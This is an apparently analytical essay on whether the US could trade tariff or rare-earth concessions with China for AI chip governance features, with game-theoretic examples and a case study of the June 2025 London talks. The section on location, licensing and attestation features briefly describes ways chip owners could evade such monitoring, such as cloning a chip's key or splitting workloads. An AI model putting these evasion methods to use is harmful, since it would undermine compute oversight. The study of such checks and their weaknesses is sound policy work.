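# Linking AI chip governance to US–China bargains over rare earths and tariffs

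## What could be traded: chip features, export controls, rare earths and tariffs

Since 2025 the United States and China have bargained at the same time over US export controls on technology (especially AI chips), Chinese export controls on rare earths, and the tariffs each country charges on the other's goods. The results have been short truces in which each government suspends some of its restrictions for a fixed period while talks continue. Over the same years, researchers and some US legislators have proposed building functions into AI chips that would let an outsider check a chip's location or limit what it does, mostly to counter smuggling and police future agreements on AI. In principle, one government could also ask the other for such functions in return for lower tariffs or a steadier supply of rare-earth magnets.

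### AI chips and the US export licence

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work in training or running an AI model. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the best-known ones, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Developers link them in large clusters. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a leading developer using more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It also cites an estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules for them can leave ordinary electronics alone. Chinese companies also design AI chips. *U.S., China Ease Rare Earth and Chip Export Controls* (Liu and Lu, 2025) lists Huawei's Ascend line, Baidu's Kunlun and the firm Cambricon, among others.

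An export control forbids sending listed goods, software or technology abroad without a government licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. A company that wants to ship a controlled chip tells BIS the recipient, quantity and intended use, and BIS can approve, refuse, or approve with conditions. The rules still apply after the sale, so a foreign firm that resells an Nvidia chip to a forbidden buyer also breaks US law. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) quotes the official US position that "the law follows the goods". Illegal resale is harder to catch, because BIS has few staff and inspections can fail. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which the accused allegedly set out dummy servers with serial-number stickers in place of equipment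 that had already gone to China.

Nvidia needs US export licences, so Washington can influence how it builds its chips. BIS could refuse a licence for any chip that lacks a given function, and the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require location checks for exported AI chips. Huawei needs no US licence to sell an Ascend chip to a customer in Shanghai, so BIS can't use licensing to impose conditions on that sale.

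The United States claims some authority over Huawei's Ascend chips. In May 2025, as Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* recounts, the Commerce Department warned companies that using them "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, which angered the Chinese government. Such a warning may deter customers outside China, but it cannot put new firmware (the low-level software built into a device) on a chip. Huawei would have to do that, and it is hard to imagine the company agreeing to do so for a foreign government without Beijing's approval. Adding features to Chinese chips therefore depends on China's consent, and Beijing could ask for something in return.

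### Location, renewable licences and attested use

A chip governance feature is a function in a chip's hardware, firmware or supporting software that lets someone verify or restrict where or how the chip is used.

Location verification is the nearest to use. Each chip holds a secret cryptographic key. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge over the internet, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server checks the signature and times the exchange. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so

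distance ≤ 200 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2),

or 100 km for each millisecond of round trip. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 km away. A chip on the Chinese island of Hainan, roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, could not answer over fibre in less than about 20.

The calculation gives only an upper limit on distance. Cables bend and routers add delay, so a chip usually looks farther away than it is, and several servers have to take measurements so that the overlap of their circles narrows the area. An owner can also add delay on purpose, but a slow reply only fails to show that the chip is where it should be, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could then assume the worst. Fast replies are more worrying. If servers convert delays into distances by assuming ordinary, congested internet routes, they will place a chip on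 a direct private line too close. Radio and satellite links are faster still, because their signals travel about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would allow 150 km of distance per millisecond of round trip. Worse, an owner who managed to read the secret key could load it onto another chip in a permitted country, and that chip would answer in place of the missing one.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method as highly feasible but relatively imprecise. It can tell Malaysia from China, but perhaps not which side of a border a data centre is on. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, which is little by the industry's standards. They also report that Nvidia is developing its own version. The method does not work while chips are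 in transit, because a chip in a crate cannot respond.

A stronger feature is the time-limited or usage-limited licence, also called offline licensing. The licence is a digital file that the chip reads, not an export licence. A meter on the chip counts its work, for example in clock cycles. Once the chip has done the work its licence covers, it shuts down or slows sharply until the owner loads a new one. The issuer signs each licence so that the chip can reject forgeries, and includes the chip's identity and a rising serial number so that the owner cannot share or reuse it. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, argued that a firmware update could add a basic version to existing chips within a year if they had certain common security features, which the H100 appeared to have. One of these features stops an owner from reinstalling old firmware, but *Mechanisms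 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges the H100's version probably too weak. Petrie also conceded that a firmware-only design would not withstand physical attack on the chip.

Whoever issues the licences can also stop issuing them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents this as the feature's appeal, because it would give a national regulator or a treaty body a pause button. Asking a government to accept the feature on its own country's chips is a much bigger demand than asking it to accept a location check, since a foreign or shared authority could switch off its data centres.

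Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity, software or use. The signed reply in a location check is a simple case. To attest to its use, a chip measures its own activity in a protected area that the owner cannot alter, then signs the result. An inspector can then confirm how much computation a training run used without seeing the model or the data. O'Gara and colleagues describe more ambitious versions that would distinguish AI work from other computing or show that a developer had run particular safety tests. They also list ways to evade these checks, such as splitting a job among several data centres so that no single report looks large. As with the other two features, the manufacturer installs the keys and writes the firmware. An American inspector of Ascend chips would therefore have to rely on Huawei's engineering or on some means of checking it.

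### Rare earths, from ore to magnet

Rare earths are seventeen metals that are fairly plentiful in the Earth's crust but seldom concentrated enough to mine at a profit. They are also difficult to separate because they are chemically so similar. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), permanent magnets account for about 95% of rare-earth consumption by value. The strongest common type contains neodymium and praseodymium, often with some dysprosium and terbium, and is used in electric cars, wind turbines, weapons and data centres.

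Making a rare earth magnet takes many steps. Miners dig and crush the ore and concentrate the useful minerals. Chemical plants then separate the mixture into individual oxides, which is where most of the technical difficulty lies. Other plants turn the oxides into metals and then into alloy powders, and magnet makers press the powder and heat it until it fuses (sintering). China's control is greatest in the later steps. The mining estimates come from the IEA and from Johnston's *Rare Earths* (2026), a US Geological Survey data sheet. The latest refining figure comes from the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026).

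| Step | China's share of world output | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mining, magnet rare earths only | 60% (2024) | IEA |
| Mining, all rare earths | about 69% (2025) | Johnston |
| Refining, including separation | 85% (2025), down from over 90% in 2023 | IEA |
| Sintered permanent magnets | 94% (2024), up from about 50% in 2005 | IEA |

Rare earths cost little compared with the damage a shortage can do. According to the IEA, they make up about 40% of the cost of a magnet but less than 1% of the value of a car, yet a factory cannot finish the car without magnets. When China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and their magnets in April 2025, some carmakers temporarily cut production or closed plants.

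Those licences remain in force. China announced much wider controls in October 2025 and suspended them a month later. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the suspension has been extended to 10 January 2027.

China's export licensing system can hold back supply without a ban. Under the rules translated in CSET's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2026), an ordinary licence covers one shipment to one end user. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) has 45 working days, about nine weeks, to decide on an application once it has accepted it. Time spent consulting experts or inspecting the buyer doesn't count towards that limit, and no limit applies if the case must go to the State Council, China's cabinet. MOFCOM can suspend a licence after granting it, and customs officers may not release goods without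 one. Trusted exporters can apply for a general licence, which allows repeated shipments for up to three years, so officials can also speed up trade with chosen customers.

In practice the waits have often been long. Porylo, in *China Export Controls Concerning*, reported in December 2025 that 40% of firms responding to a survey by the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China had seen approvals run past the official limit. In April 2026 the chamber reported only marginal improvement (European Chamber, 2026). The chamber lobbies for the firms affected, but no other account of the process is much more favourable. Arcesati and Junusova (2025), in *Beijing's rare-earths export licensing system*, leave open how much of the delay is policy and how much is due to a small office having more applications than it can handle. They point out that for a while delay can disrupt production as much as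 refusal does, and that Beijing can plausibly deny intending it. That ambiguity is useful to a negotiator, but it also makes a promise to restore supply hard to check, since a month of slow approvals might be caused by a backlog rather than a broken promise.

Rare earth supply can shrink even without an official decision. Smith (2026), in *China rare earth firms halt some US shipments over geopolitical worries*, reports that some Chinese suppliers were turning down American orders in September 2026 because they feared repercussions from Beijing. China has also formally restricted exports. In July 2026 it barred exports of dual-use goods (those with civilian and military uses) to 14 European organisations unless they had special authorisation, according to S&P Global's *China bans rare earth exports to 14 European companies* (2026).

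China's rare earth leverage should weaken with time. Its share of refining has fallen recently because of new refineries in the United States and higher output in Malaysia, and the IEA projects that the share will be 70% by 2035 if planned projects open on schedule. Magnet plants outside China are opening much more slowly.

### Tariffs

A tariff is a tax that an importer pays when goods enter the country. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to set tariffs, and Congress has passed several laws giving parts of that power to the president. How fast a president can act depends on which law he uses. Through 2025 President Trump relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law on national emergencies, and rates changed within days. In April 2025, US tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145% and Chinese tariffs on American goods reached 125%.

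DLA Piper's *US Supreme Court holds IEEPA does not authorize tariffs* (2026) explains that the Court ruled on 20 February 2026 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the president no power to impose tariffs. Quartz reported that Trump announced a replacement the same day, a 10% tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, due to start within days. Section 122 caps the rate at 15% and runs for 150 days unless Congress extends it. Other laws listed by The Daily Signal, including Section 301 of the same act and Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, allow higher and longer-lasting tariffs, but only after an official investigation. The president can still lower or suspend such tariffs quickly, as a truce requires, but a sudden return to rates like those of 2025 is now a less credible threat. China's government sets tariffs by announcement, and on 9 November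 2026 it extended its tariff suspensions along with the pause on rare-earth controls.

### Access, features and the link between them

Chip access is permission to buy or rent advanced chips, and it can be conditional on chip features. For example, the United States might let a country buy more Nvidia chips if those chips report their location. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable monitoring could reduce the need for broad export controls, although they expect governments to demand very high confidence before relaxing any. Washington can grant access with a licence and withdraw it later, whereas adding a feature requires engineering work, a willing manufacturer and, for a Chinese chip, China's permission.

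Issue linkage means making a concession or threat on one subject depend on what happens on another, for example cutting a tariff in return for magnets. Compartmentalisation means keeping disputes apart so that trouble in one does not stop cooperation in another. US governments long kept export controls separate in this way. According to Just Security, they refused to trade controls away because they held that national security should not be exchanged for commercial gain, until the talks of 2025 made such exchanges normal. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026), 27% of respondents linked slow US licensing to Chinese retaliation in their sector, including in rare-earth approvals, though only about twenty companies answered.

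Washington and Beijing have bargained openly over chip access, but it is much less clear whether chip features have been part of those bargains, or could be. The United States would be asking for these features while also asking for rare earths, and it cannot use a tariff cut it has already traded for magnets to get location checks as well. It is also unclear whether the United States could obtain features on Chinese chips in such a trade, and whether linking the issues would increase its leverage or make chip governance vulnerable to unrelated disputes between the two governments.

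## How joining two disputes changes a bargain

Economists and political scientists have studied issue linkage since the 1970s, mostly in trade, alliances and environmental agreements. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most well-publicised attempts at linkage came from countries trying to extend their bargaining power from one area to others. They added a second motive, mutual gain. Two governments can trade concessions on different subjects and so reach agreements that neither subject would support on its own.

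### Linkage by exchange

Suppose the United States wants location verification on Chinese AI chips, and China wants a tariff cut. The invented numbers below represent how much better or worse off each government thinks it would be compared with no deal.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification on Chinese chips | +5 | −3 |
| US tariff cut | −2 | +4 |
| Both together | +3 | +1 |

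China won't install the feature for nothing, because it would lose 3, and the United States won't cut the tariff for nothing, because it would lose 2. If they trade one for the other, both gain. This works because each government gives up something that the other values more, even if the two subjects are otherwise unrelated.

The example assumes that the values simply add up, so that the feature leaves China 3 worse off whatever happens to the tariff. It also assumes that each government knows what the package is worth to it, that both will deliver, and that the United States has no better use for its tariff cut. The last assumption is doubtful, because the United States also wants rare-earth magnets. Suppose a promise of steady magnet supplies would leave China 1 worse off and the United States 6 better off. Trading the tariff cut for magnets would leave the United States 4 better off and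 China 3 better off, so both would prefer it to the chip deal. If the United States asked for both magnets and the chip feature in return for the same tariff cut, China would gain 4 − 1 − 3 = 0 and have no reason to agree. If the feature left China 4 worse off instead of 3, China would lose by agreeing, so an American negotiator who insisted on the feature would get neither the feature nor the magnets.

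Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, argued that adding an issue can create or widen a zone of possible agreement (the range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal), but can also shrink or destroy it. He also warned that extra issues bring unforeseen complications and require more information. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, likewise note that linking issues raises transaction costs. A deal on chip features and tariffs, for example, would need chip engineers and customs officials to agree on what each side had delivered.

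The values can also change. Haas (1980), in *Why Collaborate?*, argued that as governments' knowledge and aims change, they redefine the issues and therefore which ones they link. Chinese officials might put the cost of location checks well below 3 if they came to see the checks as a routine anti-smuggling measure. If they saw them as a first step towards foreign control of Chinese computing, they would put the cost far above 4, and the tariff cut in the example would no longer be enough.

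Neither government knows how much the other values each issue. Trager (2024) points out in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* that bargaining over several issues helps, because countries often admit that they care less about one issue than another. Each side then learns what the other would fight for. The political scientist James Morrow was more sceptical, arguing in 1992 that the other side may read an offer to link issues as a sign of weakness. Both effects seem plausible here. By offering a tariff cut for a chip feature, Washington would show Beijing that it wants the feature badly, and Beijing could then demand more in return.

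### Linkage by threat

The United States could instead demand the feature and threaten a new tariff if China refused. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that China would lose 4 from this tariff and the United States would lose 2. China would lose only 3 by complying, so it should comply if it believes the threat. The United States would then gain 5 and give up nothing, compared with a gain of 3 from the exchange.

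China, however, would end up 3 worse off than before the demand, whereas the exchange would have left it 1 better off. It would have good reason to comply as little as possible, or to answer with a threat of its own, such as holding back magnets. It might also doubt the American threat, because carrying it out after China refused would leave the United States 2 worse off and still without the feature. Stein's *The Politics of Linkage* (1980) uses games with two players and two choices each to distinguish mutual linkage from coerced and threat-induced linkage.

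An offer can be hard to tell from a threat. Suppose the United States raises a tariff in April and offers in May to remove it in return for a chip feature. The deal would leave China better off than it was in May, but China would be making a concession to regain what it had in March. Many of the concessions in the US–China truces are like this, since each government has suspended measures it adopted during the dispute. If governments can regularly win concessions by lifting new restrictions, they have a reason to create more.

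### Keeping the promises

No court can force the United States or China to honour such a bargain, so each government has to find it worth keeping. Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, treats this as a game that two governments play repeatedly, with no fixed end. A government that cheats makes a one-off gain, g. The other government then stops cooperating for good, and the cheater loses the value of the deal, v, in every later period. Governments care less about later periods, so each one counts for only a fraction, δ, of the one before. The total future loss is

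v(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = v·δ/(1 − δ),

and a promise holds if g is no larger than this. In Limão's model δ is the product of two numbers, one for the government's patience and one for the chance that the relationship continues for another period.

Take δ = 0.8, so δ/(1 − δ) = 4. The other numbers are also invented and are the same for both governments.

| | Gain from cheating (g) | Value per period (v) | Future loss (4v) | Does the promise hold? |
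|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip deal alone | 6 | 1 | 4 | No |
| Trade deal alone | 4 | 3 | 12 | Yes |
| Both, with shared punishment | 10 | 4 | 16 | Yes |

Under shared punishment, cheating on either deal ends both. A government that plans to cheat on chips therefore has no reason to keep honouring the trade deal, so it cheats on both and gains 10. It then loses 16, so it does better to keep both promises. McGinnis (1986), in *Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, showed formally that linking several repeated games can allow cooperation in games where it would be irrational if each were played alone.

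The pooled deal holds only because the trade deal's margin is larger than the chip deal's shortfall. On its own, the trade deal had a margin of 8 and the chip deal fell short by 2, so the pooled margin is 6. If the trade deal were worth only 1.2 per period, it would still hold alone, because the gain from breaking it would be 4 and the loss 4.8. But the pooled gain of 10 would exceed the pooled loss of 8.8, and a government would do better to break both promises. Adding a chip deal could therefore cause the collapse of a trade deal that would otherwise have survived.

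Limão's general result is similar. Linking two independent policies moves enforcement from one to the other without creating more of it. If tariffs are easier to enforce, linkage strengthens cooperation on the other issue but raises tariffs. This supports a common objection to linkage within the World Trade Organization (WTO), that it would weaken trade cooperation to advance other goals.

Linkage can create enforcement, but Spagnolo's *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* shows that the issues must be substitutes, meaning that cooperation on one makes cooperation on the other matter less. Losing both at once then hurts more than the two separate losses added together, which makes the shared punishment more severe. If the issues are complements, the effect reverses. (Limão's condition that tariffs and environmental taxes be "strategic complements" agrees with this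 despite the wording, because cooperation there means lowering tariffs and raising taxes.) Chip features and magnets look close to independent, since a carmaker needs the same magnets whether or not Huawei's chips report their location. Linking them would therefore mostly move enforcement from one issue to the other rather than add to it.

The calculation also depends on the shared punishment being believable. Suppose the United States catches China disabling the location checks. To carry out the punishment, the United States must also end a trade deal that is worth 3 per period to it and that China may still be willing to honour. It would be tempted to protest the chip violation but keep the trade deal. If China expects this, it expects to lose only the chip deal by cheating on chips. The comparison then goes back to 6 against 4, and the promise fails. Limão assumes that governments will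 carry out the punishment, but acknowledges that they might prefer to renegotiate.

The model also assumes that each government sees, at the end of every period, what the other did. Chip features are partly meant to meet this condition, but a location check that an owner can fool would miss some of the cheating. With magnet licences, a government might mistake a backlog for cheating and punish it. If every suspicious delay ended both deals, neither would last long.

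### Exposure to the other dispute

A linked chip deal can collapse because of a quarrel about something else, even if neither side cheats on chips. Suppose, again with invented percentages, that a separate chip deal has a 5% chance of collapsing each year. Its chance of lasting five years is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If the deal is linked to trade so that a serious trade quarrel also ends it, and such a quarrel has a 20% chance of breaking out each year, that chance falls to (0.95 × 0.80)⁵, or about 25%.

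The example assumes that the two risks are independent and stay the same from year to year. It also assumes that linkage does not make the chip deal itself safer, although linkage is meant to discourage cheating. But even if linkage removed the 5% risk, the trade quarrels alone would leave the deal only a 33% chance (0.80⁵) of lasting five years. The result depends more on how often a trade quarrel ends the chip deal. If only one quarrel in four did so, and the 5% risk remained, the five-year chance would be about 60%.

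The comparison with 77% matters only if the chip deal could exist on its own. In the earlier example it could not, because cheating was too profitable, so a 25% chance of five years of location checks may be better than no chance. If China would accept location checks for its own reasons, or in return for something else related to chips, linking them to tariffs adds risk for little benefit.

A high risk of quarrels also weakens enforcement, because governments care less about a future they may never reach. If each period in the two deals with δ = 0.8 is a year, and that figure did not yet include the 20% risk of a trade quarrel, including it lowers δ to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The future loss from cheating then falls from 4v to about 1.8v. The trade deal still holds alone, since its gain from cheating is 4 and its future loss is about 5.3. The pooled deal fails, because its gain of 10 now exceeds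 its loss of about 7.1. Linkage therefore helps a chip deal most when the trade relationship is already fairly stable.

*Linkage Politics* (Lohmann 1997) finds that linking the punishments for breaking domestic and international bargains can support cooperation in both, but a breach in one can then end cooperation in the other. Under some conditions, governments do better to keep the two bargains separate.

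Keeping the two deals separate is harder when one was given in exchange for the other. Washington and Beijing could sign a chip deal and a tariff deal on the same day and give each its own rules for withdrawal, which would protect the chip feature from a tariff dispute. But in the first example, China accepted the feature only to get the tariff cut, and it would be better off by 3 if it could remove the feature and keep the cut. Linking the deals gives China a reason to honour the chip deal, but it also exposes that deal to trade disputes.

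### Statistical evidence

Davis (2001), in *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions*, tested the effect of linkage on farm trade, where governments in Japan and Europe had long resisted American demands to open their markets. The data cover 156 negotiations between the United States and Japan and 114 between the United States and the European Union, from 1970 to 1999. Davis scored each negotiation from 0 to 3 for how firmly its agenda tied farm products to other sectors, and classed its outcome as no, minor or major liberalisation. For Japan, the strongest link, compared with none, raised the estimated probability of major liberalisation by 70 percentage points, plus or minus 11, with other factors held constant. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, reports that linkage also encouraged liberalisation in Europe.

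Davis attributes the effect to domestic lobbying. In the Uruguay Round, the world trade talks of 1986 to 1994, countries had to accept or reject the agreement as a whole. Japanese exporters who wanted its industrial provisions therefore had a reason to argue for farm concessions, and their association publicly urged the government to be more flexible. Japan ended its ban on rice imports in 1993. At an Asia-Pacific trade meeting in 1998, where countries could choose the pace in each sector, Japanese businesses said little about fish, and the government refused to make concessions on it.

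Threats had a smaller estimated effect. Going from no threat to the most severe kind added 38 points, but that figure is an extrapolation, because the top of the scale means the United States actually imposes sanctions, and no farm dispute with Japan got that far. The effect also depended on the ruling party's share of seats in Japan's lower house. When the United States made a specific threat, the probability of major liberalisation was about 15% if the party held 40% of the seats and 74% if it held 60%. Davis argues that a government with a thin majority could not risk angering farmers by giving in to foreign pressure.

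The 70-point estimate needs some caution because Davis counted each commodity as a separate case, so one set of talks could supply many cases that were not independent. The Uruguay Round supplied about 21 of the Japanese cases, and all of them received the top score, so the estimate may partly reflect other features of that round. The estimate also concerns links that a formal agenda makes hard to undo. Two-country talks that merely covered several sectors scored 1, and the US–China talks look more like those. For a comparable mechanism to work in China, exporters would have to want lower tariffs enough to press for chip features, and have the influence to do so.

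Military alliances are a closer parallel in one respect, because governments have offered trade concessions to secure agreements on defence. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, compared European alliance negotiations from 1860 to 1945 in which one side offered trade cooperation with similar ones in which nobody did. The study included negotiations that failed. Poast's dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, estimates that trade offers raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points. The estimate falls to at most 23 points after allowing for offers that historians may not have recorded.

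The estimate rests on few cases. The full data set, which starts in 1815, contains 308 negotiations, of which 181 ended in agreement. Only 20 included an economic offer, and only 12 of those concerned trade. For 1815 to 1859, the same method gives a fall of 51 points. That sample is very small, but a reasonable explanation is that most European governments did not yet value free trade, so an offer of it gave them little reason to agree. A tariff concession would likewise do little for a chip deal if Beijing expected a later president or a court to reverse it.

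There is less evidence on whether linkage helps governments keep agreements. *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (Poast 2013) studied buffer states, which lie between two recently warring rivals and so struggle to find reliable allies. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded and occupied less often than other buffer states, and their allies opportunistically broke the terms less often. The trade provisions may have caused this, or governments may have added them mainly to alliances they already intended to honour. The United States and China also lack the shared interest in defence that gives allies a reason to keep their agreements.

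## London, June 2025: chip-design software exchanged for magnets

In June 2025 American and Chinese negotiators met in London and agreed to ease export controls. China would approve rare-earth shipments faster, and the United States would lift restrictions it had imposed weeks earlier, including a licence requirement on chip-design software. Neither government is known to have raised chip governance features, but the deal departed from American officials' long-standing refusal to bargain over export controls.

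### China's April licences

President Trump ordered new tariffs on 2 April 2025. Two days later China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The Ministry of Commerce's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) also requires licences for samarium-cobalt magnets and for any neodymium magnet that contains terbium or dysprosium. The rule took effect on the day it was published and applies to exports to every country.

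Other neodymium magnets need no licence but share a customs code with the controlled ones, as SMM's *Rare earth permanent magnets exports in April 2025 hit a record low* explains. Customs officers can hold a shipment while they question its declaration, so the rule slowed trade in uncontrolled magnets too. By May, China's magnet exports had fallen 77% from their March level, and those to the United States had fallen about 92%.

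| Month in 2025 | Magnet exports to all countries (tonnes) | To the United States (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| March | 5,325 | about 585 |
| April | 2,627 | – |
| May | 1,238 | 46 |
| June | 3,188 | 353 |
| July | 5,577 | 619 |

The totals are Chinese customs figures from SMM's *China's Rare Earth Permanent Magnet Material Imports and Exports* (2025), *China rare earth magnet exports jump 158% after trade truce* and Kitco (2025). The US figure for July comes from Bloomberg Government's *China’s Magnet Exports to US Hit Six-Month High After Truce* (2025). The US figure for March is calculated from *China’s rare earth magnet exports fall 1.6% in March* (2026), which gives shipments for March 2026 as 406 tonnes, 30.6% less than a year earlier.

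Factories soon ran short of magnets. Ford stopped making its Explorer in Chicago for a week in May, Suzuki suspended production of its Swift, and several European parts suppliers shut plants or production lines. *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports these cases and estimates that by June China had approved only about a quarter of the hundreds of licence applications it had received.

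### The Geneva truce and the Ascend guidance

The two governments announced a tariff truce in Geneva on 12 May. Each removed 91 percentage points of the tariffs it had added in April and suspended another 24 points for 90 days. US tariffs on Chinese goods fell from 145% to 30%, and Chinese tariffs on American goods fell from 125% to 10%. In the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), China promised to "suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures" it had taken against the United States since 2 April. The United States made no promises about its own export controls.

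The governments disagreed about whether that promise covered the rare-earth licences. American officials thought it did, since China had introduced them two days after the tariffs. In early April China had also put 28 American entities on one blacklist and 17 on another, and it lifted those restrictions on 14 May. Geopolitechs' *Why the U.S. Accused China of Breaking the Geneva Deal* sets out the likely Chinese argument that the licences, unlike the blacklistings, applied to everyone and were not aimed at the United States, so China could keep requiring them as long as it went on reviewing applications. An American trade specialist speaking to S&P Global similarly contrasted the licences with China's earlier export bans on gallium and germanium, which clearly targeted the United States.

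On 13 May, the day after the joint statement, BIS published its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), which covered Huawei's Ascend chips. GP10 forbids anyone to buy, sell or use a controlled item while knowing that it is connected with an export violation. BIS reasoned that advanced Chinese chips were probably designed with American software, or made on equipment derived from American technology, without the necessary licences. It would therefore presume that the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D had been produced in violation of US export rules, and anyone using them risked fines or prison.

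BIS soon deleted the words "anywhere in the world" from its press release but kept the guidance. On 21 May MOFCOM warned that anyone who helped carry out the guidance might be breaking China's law against foreign sanctions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens ‘Legal’ Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance on Huawei* (2025). A company could now face American penalties for using an Ascend chip and Chinese penalties for refusing to. Trivium China's *Breakdown* (2025) reported that Chinese officials also said the guidance could derail the trade talks.

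The guidance cannot have caused the magnet shortage, because exports had already halved in April, but it may have made Beijing less willing to end it. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese officials regarded the guidance as the first breach of the spirit of the Geneva agreement. It also quotes a Chinese legal expert who noted that the joint statement contained no standstill clause (a promise not to add new restrictions). Some of the delay may also have been administrative. The head of the American Chamber of Commerce in China said officials were still working through their new approval system.

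### The letters to the software companies

Modern chips have too many transistors to lay out by hand, so engineers depend on electronic design automation (EDA) software. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens hold more than 70% of the Chinese market for it. In late May, BIS informed all three by letter that they needed a licence to supply this software to China.

BIS can impose such a requirement by letter without publishing a rule. According to *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025), a client note from the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, BIS normally names particular buyers in these letters, but this time the letters applied to all of China. Chinese companies could keep using software already installed, but the suppliers could no longer send updates or patches. Kirkland & Ellis suggested that BIS might withdraw the letters if relations improved.

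The Commerce Department also restricted exports of jet-engine technology, nuclear materials and ethane, a component of natural gas used to make plastics. Loaded ethane tankers sat idle at American ports. The State Department said it would revoke the visas of some Chinese students. Transport Topics' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks* reports that Commerce imposed some of the export controls without telling other agencies that usually take part in such decisions.

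On 30 May Trump wrote that China had "totally violated" the Geneva agreement, and his trade representative, Jamieson Greer, accused it of "slow rolling" its compliance. MOFCOM replied on 2 June that the United States, not China, had violated the Geneva consensus. *China slams U.S. for 'exacerbating the uncertainty' by limiting chip design software* (Bodeen, 2025) lists the ministry's complaints as the AI chip guidance, the software restrictions and the student visas.

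### What each side offered in London

Trump and Xi Jinping spoke by telephone on 5 June. MOFCOM announced on 7 June that it had approved some rare-earth applications, and the London talks opened on 9 June. That morning Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, described the expected bargain on television. Export Compliance Daily's *US Offers to Lift Some Chip Controls* quotes him as saying that after a "handshake" the United States would ease its export controls and China would release rare earths "in volume". He ruled out easing controls on the "very, very high end Nvidia stuff", in which he included the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. He said that controls on "other semiconductors" were negotiable.

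Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American team, told a Senate subcommittee on 11 June that there was "no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the next day that giving China the most advanced chips was "never on the table", according to Bloomberg Law's *China Having Advanced Chips ‘Never on The Table,’ Lutnick Says* (2025). Both statements are strictly compatible with the deal, which released chip-design software but no AI chips. But Lutnick had also said on 11 June that when China "pulled out their card of these rare earth magnets, we put in ours". That is hard to reconcile with the testimony of Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who told Congress on 12 June that he had not approved any export controls to gain leverage in the trade talks, and that controls rested on assessments of national security and foreign policy.

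The openness of the exchange was new. CSIS's *London Calling* recalls that officials under President Biden described export controls as "off the table". Beijing had long wanted to bring them into trade talks. The nearest precedent was in 2018, when Trump lifted a ban on sales to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, at Xi's request during trade negotiations, but that ban covered one company. In London the United States offered to lift controls on several industries, and officials discussed the offer on television.

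Neither government published the agreement. Pakistan Today's *US-China trade truce leaves military-use rare earth issue unresolved*, citing people briefed on the talks, reports that China promised to fast-track six-month licences for American manufacturers outside the defence sector and offered a "green channel" for trusted companies. China made no concession on samarium and other specialised rare earths for military use. Quartz's *The U.S.-China deal on rare-earth mineral exports has a time limit* adds that the six-month term was meant to preserve China's leverage if the trade war escalated again.

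Lutnick said on 26 June that China would deliver rare earths first and "we'll take down our countermeasures" afterwards. MOFCOM said the next day that China would review export applications for "eligible controlled items" and approve them "in accordance with the law", and that the United States would remove "a series of restrictive measures imposed on China accordingly" (English text in CGTN, *China, U.S. confirm details on framework to implement Geneva trade talks consensus*, 2025). "Accordingly" tied the two promises together, but "eligible" and "in accordance with the law" left China free to decide which applications to approve and how quickly.

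BIS withdrew the software letters within a week.

| Measure | Imposed | Removed | Days in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tariff increases ordered in the April escalation | 8 and 9 April | 14 May | 36 and 35 |
| Chinese blacklisting of American entities | 4 and 9 April | 14 May | 40 and 35 |
| US software letter to Siemens | 23 May | by 3 July | about 40 |
| US software letter to Synopsys | 29 May | 2 July | 34 |
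| Chinese rare-earth licences | 4 April | not removed | – |

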